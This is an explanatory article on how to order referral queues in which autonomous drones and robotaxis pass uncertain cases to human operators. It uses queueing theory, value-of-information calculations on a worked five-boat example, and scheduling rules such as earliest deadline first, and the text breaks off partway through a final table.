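# How to order the cases that autonomous vehicles refer to a human operator

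## What a referral queue is and why its order matters

A referral queue is the line of unanswered cases that autonomous vehicles have passed to a human operator. Such queues form wherever one person supervises several vehicles. Suppose an operator supervises eight drones patrolling a coast. Recognition software on each drone labels most of what the camera picks up and sends the operator a picture of anything it cannot label with confidence, such as a boat riding oddly low or a truck under a tarpaulin. The operator answers the pictures one at a time. If they arrive faster than the operator can answer them, they pile up, and some rule has to determine which one comes next.

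Military researchers have modelled this arrangement for years. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a US Navy simulation in which one operator directs aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles to defend an oil platform. The operator opens a picture of each unknown contact and marks it friend or foe, and the researchers treat each of these tasks as a customer waiting in line. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it was developing software to let one person control a mixed group of unmanned systems, according to *Pentagon Announces Development of Software to Control Drone Swarms* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

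### The path of a referral

A referral is a case that software passes to a human because the software is uncertain or has detected an anomaly. *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018) reviews work in which robots ask for help under different conditions. Some ask when the expected benefit of asking exceeds that of carrying on alone, others when their uncertainty is high, and others when a wrong decision could do serious harm.

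Once flagged, the case joins the queue. It often carries a deadline, the moment after which an answer no longer helps because the boat has left the camera's view or the drone has had to turn. The case usually leaves the queue when the operator answers it or the deadline passes. A case can also be withdrawn. *When Should AI Agents Ask* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models software agents that share one human and can keep searching for an answer while their question waits, withdrawing it if the search succeeds. The review time is how long the operator needs for one answer, including the time to work out what the picture shows and why the software flagged it.

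If no human answers a referral by its deadline, the system takes its default action. Defaults vary widely. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) tested operators on a simulated strike mission. In the most automated setting, the software announced each weapon release 30 seconds ahead and carried it out unless the operator vetoed it. (The software gave this notice for every strike, not just doubtful ones, but a referral can have the same default.) By contrast, a Waymo robotaxi that asks a remote worker to confirm that it may cross an intersection stays where it is until someone replies.

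An open queue shows the operator all waiting referrals and lets them choose which to handle. A forced queue shows one referral at a time, chosen by the system. Lewis, Chien and colleagues, in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, built both for a simulated search-and-rescue task. Their open queue was a panel with a tile for every robot, with yellow tiles for those in trouble. Their forced queue showed a single alarm, and the next one appeared only after the operator had fixed that robot or marked it "Dead".

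### Why queues form

The length of the queue depends mostly on load, which is the rate at which referrals arrive multiplied by the mean review time. Suppose each of the eight drones refers a case every 240 seconds on average, so the operator receives one every 30 seconds, and a review takes 25 seconds. The load is 25/30, or 0.83, so the operator is busy 83% of the time and has an average of five seconds to spare per case. If referrals came exactly every 30 seconds and each review took exactly 25, no case would wait.

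Real referrals come in clumps, and some take much longer than others. The simplest queueing model lets cases arrive at random, independently of one another, and lets review times vary at random around their mean (in the technical version, arrivals follow a Poisson process and review times an exponential distribution). The mean wait before the operator opens a case is then

mean wait = review time × load / (1 − load)

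which for eight drones comes to 125 seconds, five times as long as the review itself. The formula is very sensitive near the top of the range:

| Drones | Load | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42 | 18 seconds |
| 6 | 0.63 | 42 seconds |
| 8 | 0.83 | 125 seconds |
| 9 | 0.94 | 375 seconds |
| 10 | 1.04 | grows without limit |

This happens because the operator cannot use idle time to answer cases that have not arrived yet. A quiet half-minute at noon does not shorten the wait for four pictures that arrive together at 12:05, and the busier the operator is on average, the longer a group like this takes to clear. Ten drones send 150 cases an hour and the operator can answer only 144, so the backlog grows by about six cases an hour for as long as the patrol lasts.

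The model is crude in at least two ways. It assumes that a vehicle keeps referring new cases while its old ones wait. If vehicles instead stop until they get an answer, the queue can never hold more cases than there are vehicles, and overload leaves vehicles standing still. The model also assumes that the operator works equally fast at any load. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped markedly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. This patrol would reach that level with its seventh drone.

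A more serious weakness is the assumption that requests arrive independently. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The trouble began at about 5 p.m., according to Waymo's filing to California's utilities regulator (2026), and the company suspended its service about 55 minutes later. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars that operated in the affected area logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Waymo attributes some of those stops to ordinary traffic and other causes, so the figure overstates how many stops the backlog caused. Still, a single event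 prompted the same kind of request from hundreds of vehicles at once, and nobody could have predicted that surge from the average load on a normal Saturday.

Outsiders could not have worked out the average load either. Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026, or roughly 43 cars per worker, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Calculating the load from that ratio also requires knowing how often a car requests help and how long an answer takes. Seven companies replied to a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often its workers step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

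### Fan-out and the time it left out

Before anyone applied queueing models to the problem, roboticists used a simpler figure called fan-out to estimate how many vehicles one person could handle. Fan-out is neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring performance back up. If the drones' 240-second cycle consists of 215 seconds of neglect and 25 of interaction, fan-out is 9.6, so one operator should be able to manage nine.

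At nine drones the table above gives a mean wait of more than six minutes. The original formula leaves out that wait because, as Nehme and Cummings (2007) point out in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, it holds only if the operator meets every request immediately. It also requires an operator who never sits idle while a vehicle needs help and who always turns to the right vehicle. Cummings and Mitchell corrected the formula by adding waiting time to interaction time in the denominator. Waiting time rises with the number of vehicles, so one has to find the fleet size at which both sides of the equation are equal. For the coastal patrol, with the waits from the simple model, that is about five drones.

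Their own experiment gives some idea of how long aircraft wait in practice. Twelve people, three at each of four levels of automation, each supervised four simulated aircraft. When two or more aircraft needed attention together, the average time in the queue was 35 seconds. When an aircraft needed attention and the operator had not noticed, the average wait was 264 seconds. Including both kinds of waiting in the formula lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%. Groups of three are far too small to estimate those percentages precisely, but the gap between the two waits is wide and explains much of the appeal of referral. Software that flags its own problems should reduce the time they go unnoticed. The flagged cases then wait in a queue, so their order starts to matter. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* reports simulations in which the choice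 of scheduling rule alone changed how many robots one person could handle.

### Whether to refer, what to show next, what to do in silence

The designer of a referral queue can make three decisions separately: whether to refer a case, in what order to show waiting cases, and what the system does if nobody answers. People who complain about an overloaded queue often confuse the three. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) separates them in a model of a social media platform. For each new post, the software decides whether to send it for human review (the referral) and whether to leave it up or take it down in the meantime (the default). Each time a reviewer becomes free, the software also decides which post that reviewer gets (the order).

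The decisions still affect one another. Online platforms commonly refer every post whose estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng object that fixed thresholds don't account for the current length of the queue, and they propose admitting a post only when the loss that a review could prevent outweighs the congestion the post would add. That loss depends on the default. If the software would almost certainly have acted correctly without help, a review prevents very little. Decision theorists formalise this idea as the value of information.

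Waymo responded to the San Francisco backlog by reducing the number of requests its cars send to operators. It now has a system for marking a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so that they ask for help less often. Suspending the service also cut the number of requests. Neither step changes the order in which operators handle requests, although order mattered on the street. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stranded robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a jam might mean freeing particular cars first. A rule that scores each car separately can't account for one car blocking another.

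In a related result, Wang and colleagues prove that when software agents share one human, no ranking that scores each agent's question separately is optimal. The agents do not physically block one another, but they compete for the same person's time. An agent with ten minutes of other work left will not sit idle if one quick question goes ahead of its own, but it may sit idle for a long time if twenty do, so its priority depends on the other questions in the queue.

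### Delay and exclusion

Suppose three pictures arrive together and each takes 25 seconds to review. The operator finishes them at 25, 50 and 75 seconds, so the average is 50 seconds in any order. Reordering shortens the wait for one case and lengthens it for another. If review times differ and the software can predict them, showing short cases first lowers the average, and one family of ordering rules is based on this. As long as every answer still comes in time, a poor order can at worst make an important case wait longer than a trivial one.

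One of the three pictures might have a deadline of 30 seconds because the boat in it is about to round a headland. If the operator reviews that picture first, all three get a useful answer. If the operator leaves it until last, it expires, and the drone takes its default action without any human judgment about that boat.

Cases can expire well before the operator is overloaded. In the eight-drone queue, with cases answered in order of arrival, about 56% wait more than a minute and 11% more than five minutes. If cases expired after five minutes in line, only about 2% would be lost, rather than 11%, because each case that expires shortens the wait for those behind it. With a one-minute limit, about 17% would be lost. When the load is above 1, some cases are certain to expire. Twenty drones would send 300 cases an hour to an operator who can answer 144, so at least 156 an hour would go to the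 default. If reviews take similar amounts of time, the order has almost no effect on that number, but it determines which cases expire. If the software that refers uncertain cases also computes their order, it helps determine which of them a person reviews.

The two models above fall on opposite sides of this distinction. In Wang and colleagues' model, a question stays open until somebody answers it or the agent withdraws it. Each period of waiting adds a penalty, so a bad order raises the total penalty but doesn't make any question expire. Lykouris and Weng give each post a limited lifetime, after which nobody views it and a review would come too late to matter. Posts that are never reviewed also get no human verdict, so the software that learns from those verdicts can't use them to correct its mistakes.

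Making vehicles wait by default does not remove the problem, because a waiting vehicle still takes up space on the road. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records an ambulance that set out at 5:14 p.m. on the day of the power cut, met a disabled Waymo car on the way, and arrived 40 minutes late. It is unclear whether the car was waiting for an answer or had stopped for some other reason, but the effect on the ambulance was the same.

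Evidence on how to order such a queue comes from theory, simulator experiments, hospitals and military records. Decision theory and queueing theory can identify the order that loses least, given the right probabilities, deadlines and review times, but an operator rarely has those. Simulator experiments compare displays and can show that the display caused a difference, but they usually test novices in short sessions. Lewis and colleagues' volunteers, for example, had never controlled a robot and worked in 15-minute blocks. Hospitals already use software to reorder the scans waiting for a radiologist, and their records cover real patients over months. However, a radiologist normally reads every scan eventually, so hospital data are much more useful for studying delay than exclusion. Military records cover the situations closest to the drone operator's, with short deadlines and defaults that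 can kill, but they are the most fragmentary and seldom show what would have happened if the list had been in a different order.

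## What a human answer is worth, in decision theory

A human answer to a referral is worth the loss it prevents on average, and it prevents loss only if it changes what the system does. If a drone would send a patrol boat after a suspicious vessel whatever the operator replied, the reply is worth nothing, however dangerous the vessel is. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces this idea, the value of information, to work by the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956 and the engineer Ronald Howard in 1966.

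### The formula

The value of information is the expected loss of acting now, minus the expected loss of acting after the answer, minus the cost of waiting for the answer. (To get an expected loss, multiply the loss from each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results.)

Suppose a drone on the coastal patrol refers a picture of a boat, and the software puts the probability that the boat is hostile at p. The system can either intercept the boat or let it pass. Letting a hostile boat pass is a miss, and intercepting a harmless one is a false alarm. If the system lets the boat pass now, its expected loss is p × the loss of a miss. If it intercepts now, its expected loss is (1 − p) × the loss of a false alarm. Software acting alone should take whichever action has the smaller expected loss. An operator who is never wrong would prevent both mistakes, so the expected loss after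 the answer is zero. If waiting costs nothing,

value of a perfect answer = min(p × loss of a miss, (1 − p) × loss of a false alarm)

For a boat with p = 0.30 and a loss of 100 for either mistake, the expected loss is 30 if the software lets it pass and 70 if it intercepts. The software would let it pass, so a perfect answer from the operator is worth 30.

Waiting often does harm. At NASA's Mission Control, flight engineers monitored the Space Shuttle's thrusters and sometimes had to decide within moments whether to stop an engine that seemed faulty. Letting it fire could destroy the Shuttle, and stopping it too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) describes Vista, a system that helped these engineers by choosing which data to show them. The paper's method estimates how much an extra block of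 data would improve the engineer's decision, then accounts for the harm done by the delay while the engineer reads it. Data that would not change the engineer's action have no value to offset that harm.

For the boat, if each second of delay subtracts 0.1 points, perhaps because it is approaching a harbour, a 90-second review loses 9 of the 30 points it would save. At a third of a point per second, the review has no net benefit.

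Vista already had the data it might show, but a drone's software doesn't have the operator's reply in advance, so it has to find the best action for each possible reply and weight the results by how likely each reply is. Current work on software agents that ask their users questions still uses this calculation. *Value of Information* (2026) subtracts a fixed penalty per question and has the agent stop asking when no question is worth that penalty. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses separate penalties for the question and the answer. A fixed penalty suits one agent talking to one user, but in a referral queue the right penalty depends on what else is waiting.

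*Decision-theoretic human-robot communication* (Kaupp and Makarenko, 2008) describes a working system that used the value of information to decide when a robot should consult an operator during a navigation task. *Probabilistic Human-Robot Information Fusion* (Kaupp, 2008) explains that the system treats a person as an additional sensor with its own error model. It combines the person's reports with the robot's own readings, and asks only when the expected net benefit is positive. In a user study, the system did better than conventional remote control on performance, operator workload and usability. This is encouraging, but remote control demands constant attention, so many robots that steer themselves part of the time might also have reduced the workload. Comparing the system with a robot that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level would test the formula better.

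### Five boats

Suppose five pictures are waiting when the operator sits down. The losses are illustrative and in arbitrary units. The threat score is p × the loss from a miss. The value is that of a perfect answer that arrives before the deadline, assuming that waiting until then causes no loss.

| Case | p | Loss of a miss / false alarm | Review time | Deadline | Threat score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
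| A | 0.95 | 100 / 100 | 60 s | 180 s | 95 | 5 |
| B | 0.50 | 20 / 20 | 30 s | 300 s | 10 | 10 |
| C | 0.30 | 100 / 100 | 90 s | 120 s | 30 | 30 |
| D | 0.05 | 400 / 40 | 40 s | 240 s | 20 | 20 |
| E | 0.60 | 30 / 30 | 20 s | 60 s | 18 | 12 |

Asking the operator about Boat A is worth the least, even though it is the most dangerous boat. The software already assigns a 95% probability to the boat being hostile and will intercept it without help. The operator could only save the patrol a wasted trip, which has a 5% chance of happening and would mean a loss of 100.

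The software is most uncertain about boat B, where its choice is no better than a coin toss. But neither mistake would do much harm, so even a perfect answer reduces the expected loss by only 10. C is less uncertain than B and much less threatening than A, yet an answer about C is worth the most, because the software will let it pass and there is a 30% chance that this is a serious mistake.

D shows why a probability near 50% is a poor guide to which cases need a person. The software gives D a 95% probability of being harmless, but a miss would be ten times as bad as a false alarm. For a boat like this, the two actions are equally bad when p is 40/440, or about 9%. A person's answer is worth most at that point, and D is close to it at 5%, so the right action is much less certain than the classification.

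Software may be very uncertain whether a boat is a trawler or a ferry, but it has no reason to ask if it would let either pass. *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, by Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, makes this objection to an earlier method by Chernova and Veloso, in which a robot requests a demonstration whenever it can't confidently choose an action. Such a robot may ask for help when every available action leads to the same place.

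Leaving deadlines aside, suppose the operator has time for only two boats. Choosing the two with the highest threat scores, A and C, prevents an expected loss of 35. Choosing the two most uncertain, B and E, prevents 22. Choosing the two with the highest values, C and D, prevents 50.

### When silence means letting the boat pass

The values in the table are for software that takes whichever action has the smaller expected loss if nobody answers, so it intercepts A and E on its own. Many designers would not allow that, especially if intercepting meant using a weapon. Suppose instead that the system may intercept only on a human order and lets a boat pass if nobody answers.

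The expected loss without an answer is then p × the loss of a miss, which is the threat score. A perfect answer removes all of that loss, so ranking by threat gives the same order as ranking by value. A goes from last place to first, with a value of 95.

Of that 95, 90 comes from the operator's authority to order an interception, and 5 comes from what the operator can see in the picture. If the software had permission to intercept A, it could reduce the expected loss from 95 to 5 without learning anything new. For C, all 30 comes from the picture. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) draws a similar distinction in its analysis of when software should ask a question. In that analysis, an answer has no positive information value unless it changes the software's beliefs, what it is authorised to do, or the value of its later actions.

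A threat ranking is therefore reasonable if the operator is nearly always right and a boat does nothing when no answer comes. It is a poor choice if the boat acts on its own best guess instead. Designers have to decide what a boat does without an answer before they can say which boats most need an operator.

### An operator who is sometimes wrong

Real operators make mistakes. Suppose the operator is right 90% of the time, whether the boat is hostile or harmless, and the software can again intercept on its own.

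There is a 4.5% chance (0.05 × 0.9) that A is harmless and the operator says so, and a 9.5% chance (0.95 × 0.1) that A is hostile but the operator calls it harmless. So if the operator calls A harmless, the boat is still hostile with a probability of 68% (9.5 / 14), and the software should intercept it anyway. If the operator calls A hostile, the software intercepts it as planned. Neither answer changes the action, so the value of asking falls from 5 to 0.

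For C, the answer still matters. The system would follow the operator either way, and the operator's errors leave an expected loss of 10. Asking is therefore worth 30 − 10, or 20. In general, if the operator is right with probability q,

value = min(p × miss, (1 − p) × false alarm) − (1 − q) × (p × miss + (1 − p) × false alarm)

or zero if the result is negative. This gives 8 for B, 14.2 for D and 9 for E. The order of the five boats stays the same, but A drops out altogether.

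When both mistakes are equally bad, an operator is worth asking only if they are right more often than the software, which means more than 95% of the time for A and 70% for C. For D, 66% is enough, even though the software is as confident about D as about A. If the operator calls D hostile, the boat is still only 32% likely to be hostile, but a miss would be so harmful that the system should intercept.

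A single accuracy figure for all pictures is too simple, because some pictures are unreadable. If the light were so poor that the operator could judge C correctly only 70% of the time, asking about C would be worth nothing. Cai and Mostofi (2016), in *Asking for Help with the Right Question by Predicting Human Visual Performance*, tried to predict human accuracy for each picture. They used answers from online workers who had to find a person in an image to train a neural network that estimates the probability that a human would succeed. Their robot used the estimates to choose whether to rely on its own vision, ask a remote operator or drive closer for a better look.

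Cai and Mostofi report three trials at crossroads on their campus. In each, the robot had to find one person in each of three or four directions and could ask at most one question. At the first crossroads, a comparison method sent the operator a picture in which people had almost no chance of spotting anyone, while Cai and Mostofi's robot drove closer to that site instead. The average probability of success was 0.69 with the comparison method and 0.96 with theirs. At the other two crossroads, it rose from 0.71 to 1 and from 0.77 to 1. The reported improvements of 30% to 41% are relative, and correspond to 23 to 29 percentage points. They include the benefit of driving closer, so they overstate how much a better choice of question would help an operator who can only work through a queue. The effect of that choice is better isolated by the chance that the operator could answer the question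 asked, which rose from 0.27 to 1 at the second crossroads and from 0.12 to 1 at the third.

Software may also have little information about the particular operator. Muesing (2019), in *Fully Bayesian Human-Machine Data Fusion for Robust Dynamic Target Surveillance and Characterization*, points out that an operator's error rates are hard to measure in advance. His method estimates them during the work and uses the latest estimates to decide when to ask the operator. He tested it on simulated operators who ranged from novice to expert.

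*Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to several robots that share one operator. Each robot bids its expected reward with the operator in control minus its expected reward on its own. The operator helps the robot with the highest positive bid, and all the robots then update a shared estimate of the operator's skill. Robots also get a bonus for requests that would reveal more about the operator, because the other robots can use that information.

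In a simulation with four robots crossing a city, the robots averaged a score of −132 with this scheme, compared with −200 with an earlier one by Dahiya and colleagues that takes the operator's success rates as known. The improvement is large, but the humans and the scoring were artificial. The simulation deducted 2 points for attempting a stretch of the route, 4 for getting stuck and 0.75 for human help. It also assumed that the operator's skill never changed during a run, which would not hold if the operator got tired. Each robot had two minutes to compute a bid, twice boat E's whole deadline, although Costen and colleagues found that their scheme still did better with less computing time.

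A more awkward problem is that the operator may repeat the software's mistakes. Muesing warns that human reports may depend on what the software has already concluded, in which case combining the two counts the same evidence twice. Suppose the display shows the operator that the software considers C harmless, and half the time the operator agrees without looking properly. The other half, the operator judges the picture independently and is right 90% of the time. Asking about C is then worth 10 instead of 20. If the operator always agrees with the software, asking is worth nothing, even though the operator will be right about boats like C 70% of the time.

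### Looking one step ahead

Most of these methods treat each question as if it were the last one. Cohn and colleagues examined how much this simplification worsens results. Their software agent doesn't fully know how its world works and can ask an operator for one fact, such as how likely a certain move is to succeed. For every possible answer, the agent finds the plan it would adopt and compares it with its present plan. It judges both plans by what it would know after the answer, because otherwise an answer that brought bad news would seem to do harm. It then averages the gains to get what Cohn and colleagues call the expected myopic gain. The gain is myopic because the agent assumes that it will ask once and never change its plan again. The agent asks the question with the highest expected gain, provided that gain outweighs the burden of asking.

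They tested the method in two toy worlds with an operator who was always right. In one, a nine-square grid, the question about moves that the agent chose was worth 0.715 on average, compared with 0.382 for a random question and 0.740 for the best single question in hindsight. Looking only one step ahead did little harm to the choice of question there.

It was less reliable for deciding whether to ask at all. In the smaller world, the agent estimated that its question was worth 0.0212. The question added only 0.0164 when one random fact later arrived for free, and 0.0121 when two did, so the estimate was 29% too high in the first case and 75% too high in the second. A coastal patrol would face the same problem if a second drone were about to fly over boat C, because some of what the operator could tell the software would soon be available anyway.

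The value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. On the grid, waiting to ask until the answer could change the agent's next move raised the value of a question about moves from 0.715 to 0.869. Waiting made no difference to questions about rewards, which were useful from the start. A drone might likewise do better to wait to ask until it is close enough to act on the reply, if the queue is short enough for the reply to arrive in time.

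Software that evaluates one answer at a time can also treat a useful question as worthless. One answer about A from a 90% accurate operator is worth 0. But suppose a second operator, who makes mistakes independently of the first, can also look at the picture. If both call the boat harmless, the probability that it is hostile falls to 19%, and the system should let it pass. The two answers together are worth 3.1, but the software would never ask for the first.

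Scoring each picture separately causes a similar error if the pictures are related. *Optimization of Human Collaboration and Visual Scene Understanding in Robotic Operations* (Cai, 2020) shows that a robot's image classifier can provide good evidence that two objects are of the same kind even when it can't identify either. Suppose three boats like B belong to one fleet, so either all are hostile or none are. A single perfect answer settles all three and is worth 30, as much as an answer about C, but each boat scored separately would still get 10.

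### Where the numbers come from

Somebody has to choose the losses, and the order depends on their relative sizes. Multiplying every loss in the table by ten would leave the order unchanged, but changing one loss relative to the others can change it. If the loss from a miss on D were 700 instead of 400, D's value would rise from 20 to 35 and overtake C's. Raising that loss further would have little effect, because D's value can't exceed 38. Once the loss is above 760, the software intercepts D by itself, and the operator can only prevent a false alarm. For the same reason, making the loss from a miss on A a hundred times larger would raise A's threat score to 9,500 but leave its value at 5.

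Horvitz and Barry had a better basis for their figures than most. The Vista team asked experts how likely each fault was to end the mission early or destroy the Shuttle, depending on what the engineers did and how long the fault lasted. Engineers can argue about a probability like that and check parts of it against tests. Ranking the five boats by value requires somebody to put a wasted interception, a missed smuggler and a fisherman's death on one scale, which is much harder.

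The formula also requires the software to be well calibrated, so that about 95% of the boats it rates as 95% likely to be hostile turn out to be hostile. Suppose only 80% of boats like A are hostile. A perfect answer about A is then worth 20, as much as one about D. With a 90% accurate operator, it is worth 10, which moves A from last place to third. But the software still calculates a value of zero, so it doesn't refer A to the operator. Even if the operator reviewed the picture and called the boat harmless, software that combined this answer with its own 95% estimate would still intercept the boat.

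Horvitz and Barry recognised the danger and wrote that they wanted to give their system explicit ways to judge its confidence in its own diagnoses, including when a person was likely to understand the situation better. A threat ranking is less affected by the error on A, since the boat comes first whether it scores 95 or 80. Neither ranking would help if the software wrongly gave a dangerous boat like C a probability near zero, because the boat's threat score and value would both be near zero too.

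## Scheduling rules for threat, deadline and length

Which boat the operator should look at first depends on time as well as on what each answer is worth. An answer about boat C is worth the most, but it takes 90 seconds, and boat E will be gone in 60. Scheduling theory deals with such conflicts. Most of it concerns jobs that compete for one machine in a factory or one processor in a computer, and here the operator takes the machine's place.

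### Five boats against the clock

The table below compares six ordering rules, each applied to the five boats from the previous section. The boats arrived in the order A to E, and all five are waiting at time zero. An answer keeps its full value until the deadline. The operator is never wrong, never breaks off a review, and skips any boat whose review they could not finish in time. The five answers are worth 77 in total.

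| Rule | Order | Answered in time | Value | Value if the operator starts 30 seconds late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-in-first-out (FIFO) | A, B, C, D, E | A, B, D | 35 | 35 |
| Highest threat score first | A, C, D, E, B | A, D, B | 35 | 35 |
| Shortest job first (SJF) | E, B, D, A, C | E, B, D, A | 47 | 47 |
| Highest value per second first | E, D, B, C, A | E, D, B, A | 47 | 47 |
| Highest value first | C, D, E, B, A | C, D, B | 60 | 60 |
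| Earliest deadline first (EDF) | E, C, A, D, B | all five | 77 | 47 |

Under FIFO, the operator spends the first 90 seconds on A and B, which could both have waited, and by then it is too late for C and E. Ranking by threat loses the same two boats.

The threat ranking still does worse than EDF when boats do nothing unless a person answers, even though the threat score is then the value of an answer. The five answers are worth 173 in total. EDF captures all of this value, but the threat ranking captures only 125 because A takes up the operator's first minute when it could have waited for two. Even a perfect measure of importance is a poor guide to order unless it is combined with how long each case can wait.

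The example favours EDF, because the deadlines leave just enough time for every boat. If the operator starts 30 seconds late, no order allows all five to be reviewed in time. EDF then drops to 47, because the operator reviews E first and can no longer finish C. Ranking by value still yields 60. The best possible result is 65, which none of the six rules yields. The operator gets it by skipping E and reviewing C, A, D and B in that order.

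### Rules for cases that do not expire

FIFO needs no estimate of threat, value or review time, so errors in those estimates can't affect its order. It also keeps the longest wait as short as possible. If every case expires the same number of seconds after it arrives, the oldest case always has the nearest deadline, so FIFO gives the same order as EDF.

SJF minimises the average time to an answer. Each review delays every case behind it, so long reviews cause the least delay at the end of the line. If the five boats had no deadlines, the average time to an answer would be 158 seconds under FIFO and 110 under SJF. The rule needs a reasonable forecast of review times, and it treats a second of delay as equally bad for every boat.

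The c-mu rule accounts for delay being worse in some cases than in others. The operator first takes the case with the highest c × μ, where c is the penalty for each second the case waits and μ (mu) is the speed of service, or one divided by the expected review time.

The proof compares two neighbours in the line, i and j, with review times t. If i goes first, j waits t(i) seconds longer, at a cost of c(j) × t(i). If j goes first, i waits t(j) seconds longer, at a cost of c(i) × t(j). So i should go first if

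c(i) / t(i) > c(j) / t(j)

Swapping two neighbouring cases does not affect any other case. Any order that breaks the rule has at least one pair of neighbours in the wrong order, and swapping them lowers the total cost. So only an order that follows the rule can have the lowest total cost.

For example, one boat's case might add 3 points of harm for every minute it goes unanswered and take 90 seconds to review, while another's adds 1 point a minute and takes 20 seconds. Reviewing the shorter case first results in 5.8 points of harm in total, compared with 6.3 for the reverse order, even though delay is three times as harmful in the longer case.

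The c-mu rule reduces to SJF when each second of delay does the same harm for every boat. It reduces to threat order when all reviews take equally long and the harm per second of delay is proportional to the threat score. The rule also minimizes the average harm from delay in the simple queueing model, where new cases keep arriving at random.

The c-mu rule depends on costs that build up steadily, but for the boats in the table, an answer keeps its whole value until the deadline and then loses all of it. Ranking by value per second, which has the same form as the c-mu rule, captures only 47. It puts D ahead of C, although D could have waited more than three minutes and the operator had to start C within 30 seconds.

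### Earliest deadline first and overload

If some order meets every deadline, EDF does too. Suppose such an order places one boat directly before another with an earlier deadline. Swapping the two gives the boat with the earlier deadline its answer sooner. The other boat now gets its answer when the operator used to finish the pair, which was before the earlier deadline and therefore before its own. Repeating such swaps produces the EDF order without making any boat late.

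A designer can check beforehand whether EDF will succeed by adding up the review times of all boats due by each deadline. The operator needs 110 seconds for the boats due within 120 seconds and 170 seconds for those due within 180, which leaves ten seconds to spare at each deadline. If the operator started eleven seconds late, or if every review took 10% longer, C would miss its deadline by one second.

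The proof also assumes that all the boats are already waiting. Suppose only C is waiting at time zero, and E arrives ten seconds later with its deadline still at 60 seconds. An operator who has started C will be busy until 90 seconds, so E expires. An operator who knew E was coming would wait ten seconds, review E, and then finish C exactly on time. Interrupting C to review E would also work if the operator could resume C without losing any work.

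Overload does more harm if the software does not skip cases that can no longer be answered in time. An operator who starts 30 seconds late and works down the EDF list spends 90 seconds on C, answers it 20 seconds too late, and makes A late as well. The total falls from 47 to 42. With a delay of 41 seconds, the answers about E, C, A and D all come too late, and the operator earns only the 10 points for B. Skipping the two boats that were already too late to help would have given 35. A list sorted by deadline always puts the case closest to expiry first, so under sustained overload the operator keeps working on cases that are about to be lost.

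*Optimal Real-time Scheduling of Human Attention* (Yao and Zhang, 2020) describes both EDF and FIFO as maximising the number of tasks that meet their deadlines, but neither always does. Under FIFO the operator answers three of the five boats in time, while under EDF the operator answers all five. Plain EDF loses its advantage when there isn't enough time for every case. A modified version does maximise the number by going through the cases in EDF order and, whenever one would finish late, dropping the longest case accepted so far. With a 30-second delay, this rule saves four boats, the most possible, but drops C, the most valuable.

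Yao and Zhang's main objection to these rules, that meeting deadlines is not the same as getting the best performance from the robots, is better founded. In their model, a robot's performance decays while it works alone and recovers while a person helps it. They prove that if no other robot needs the operator, help should start as soon as a robot requests it. When requests overlap, their method searches for the order that loses the least performance. They tested it only in simulation.

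### Deciding which cases to give up

Finding the 65-point order means deciding which boats to abandon. If all the cases are already waiting, the scheduler can in principle check whether EDF could finish each possible selection in time, then keep the most valuable one that passes. But the number of selections grows quickly, from 32 with five boats to more than a million with 20.

An integer programme is a standard way of searching such a large set without trying every member. The designer writes the choice as a list of yes-or-no variables, with a total to maximise and limits to respect, and a general-purpose solver does the rest. Bertuccelli, Beckers and Cummings (2010), in *Developing Operator Models for UAV Search Scheduling*, wrote one for an operator who searches pictures from several drones. Each task has a reward, a search time and a moment when it becomes available. The programme chooses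 tasks and their order to maximise the total reward before the mission ends. (All tasks share that one deadline, so the problem is simpler than the one with the five boats.)

Including the operator's chance of finding the target changed the results considerably. That chance came from earlier experiments, in which operators who searched for longer were less likely to succeed. In one example with five tasks, the programme that ignored this chance chose two long searches with a combined reward of 14.3. The version that included it chose three shorter searches, with an expected reward of about 5.2. The lower figure is more realistic, because the longest search in the example had only about an 11% chance of success.

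Bertuccelli and colleagues also compared the programme with a greedy rule, which ranks tasks by value and skips any that cannot be finished in time. The programme earned about 5% more reward in one set of simulations and about 20% more in another, where searches were shorter. The greedy rule stood in for a human planner because earlier research suggested that people plan this way. The comparison did not test human planners, so the percentages are an estimate of what a scheduling aid might add.

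Variable review times are a weak point of these scheduling rules. Human search times roughly follow a log-normal distribution, in which most searches take a moderate time and a few take much longer. When Bertuccelli and colleagues replaced the average search times with randomly drawn ones, the schedule's reward was almost 10% lower than predicted.

Bertuccelli and Cummings (2011), in *Scenario-based robust scheduling for collaborative human-UAV visual search tasks*, tried to build this uncertainty into the plan. Their software draws many possible sets of search times. It then looks for a schedule with a high reward, after subtracting a penalty for the longest overrun in any of those sets. The result is a robust schedule, which usually contains fewer tasks and leaves spare time at the end. In 1,000 simulated runs it compared with the ordinary schedule as follows:

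| Schedule | Mean reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, based on average search times | 16.99 | 2.25 |
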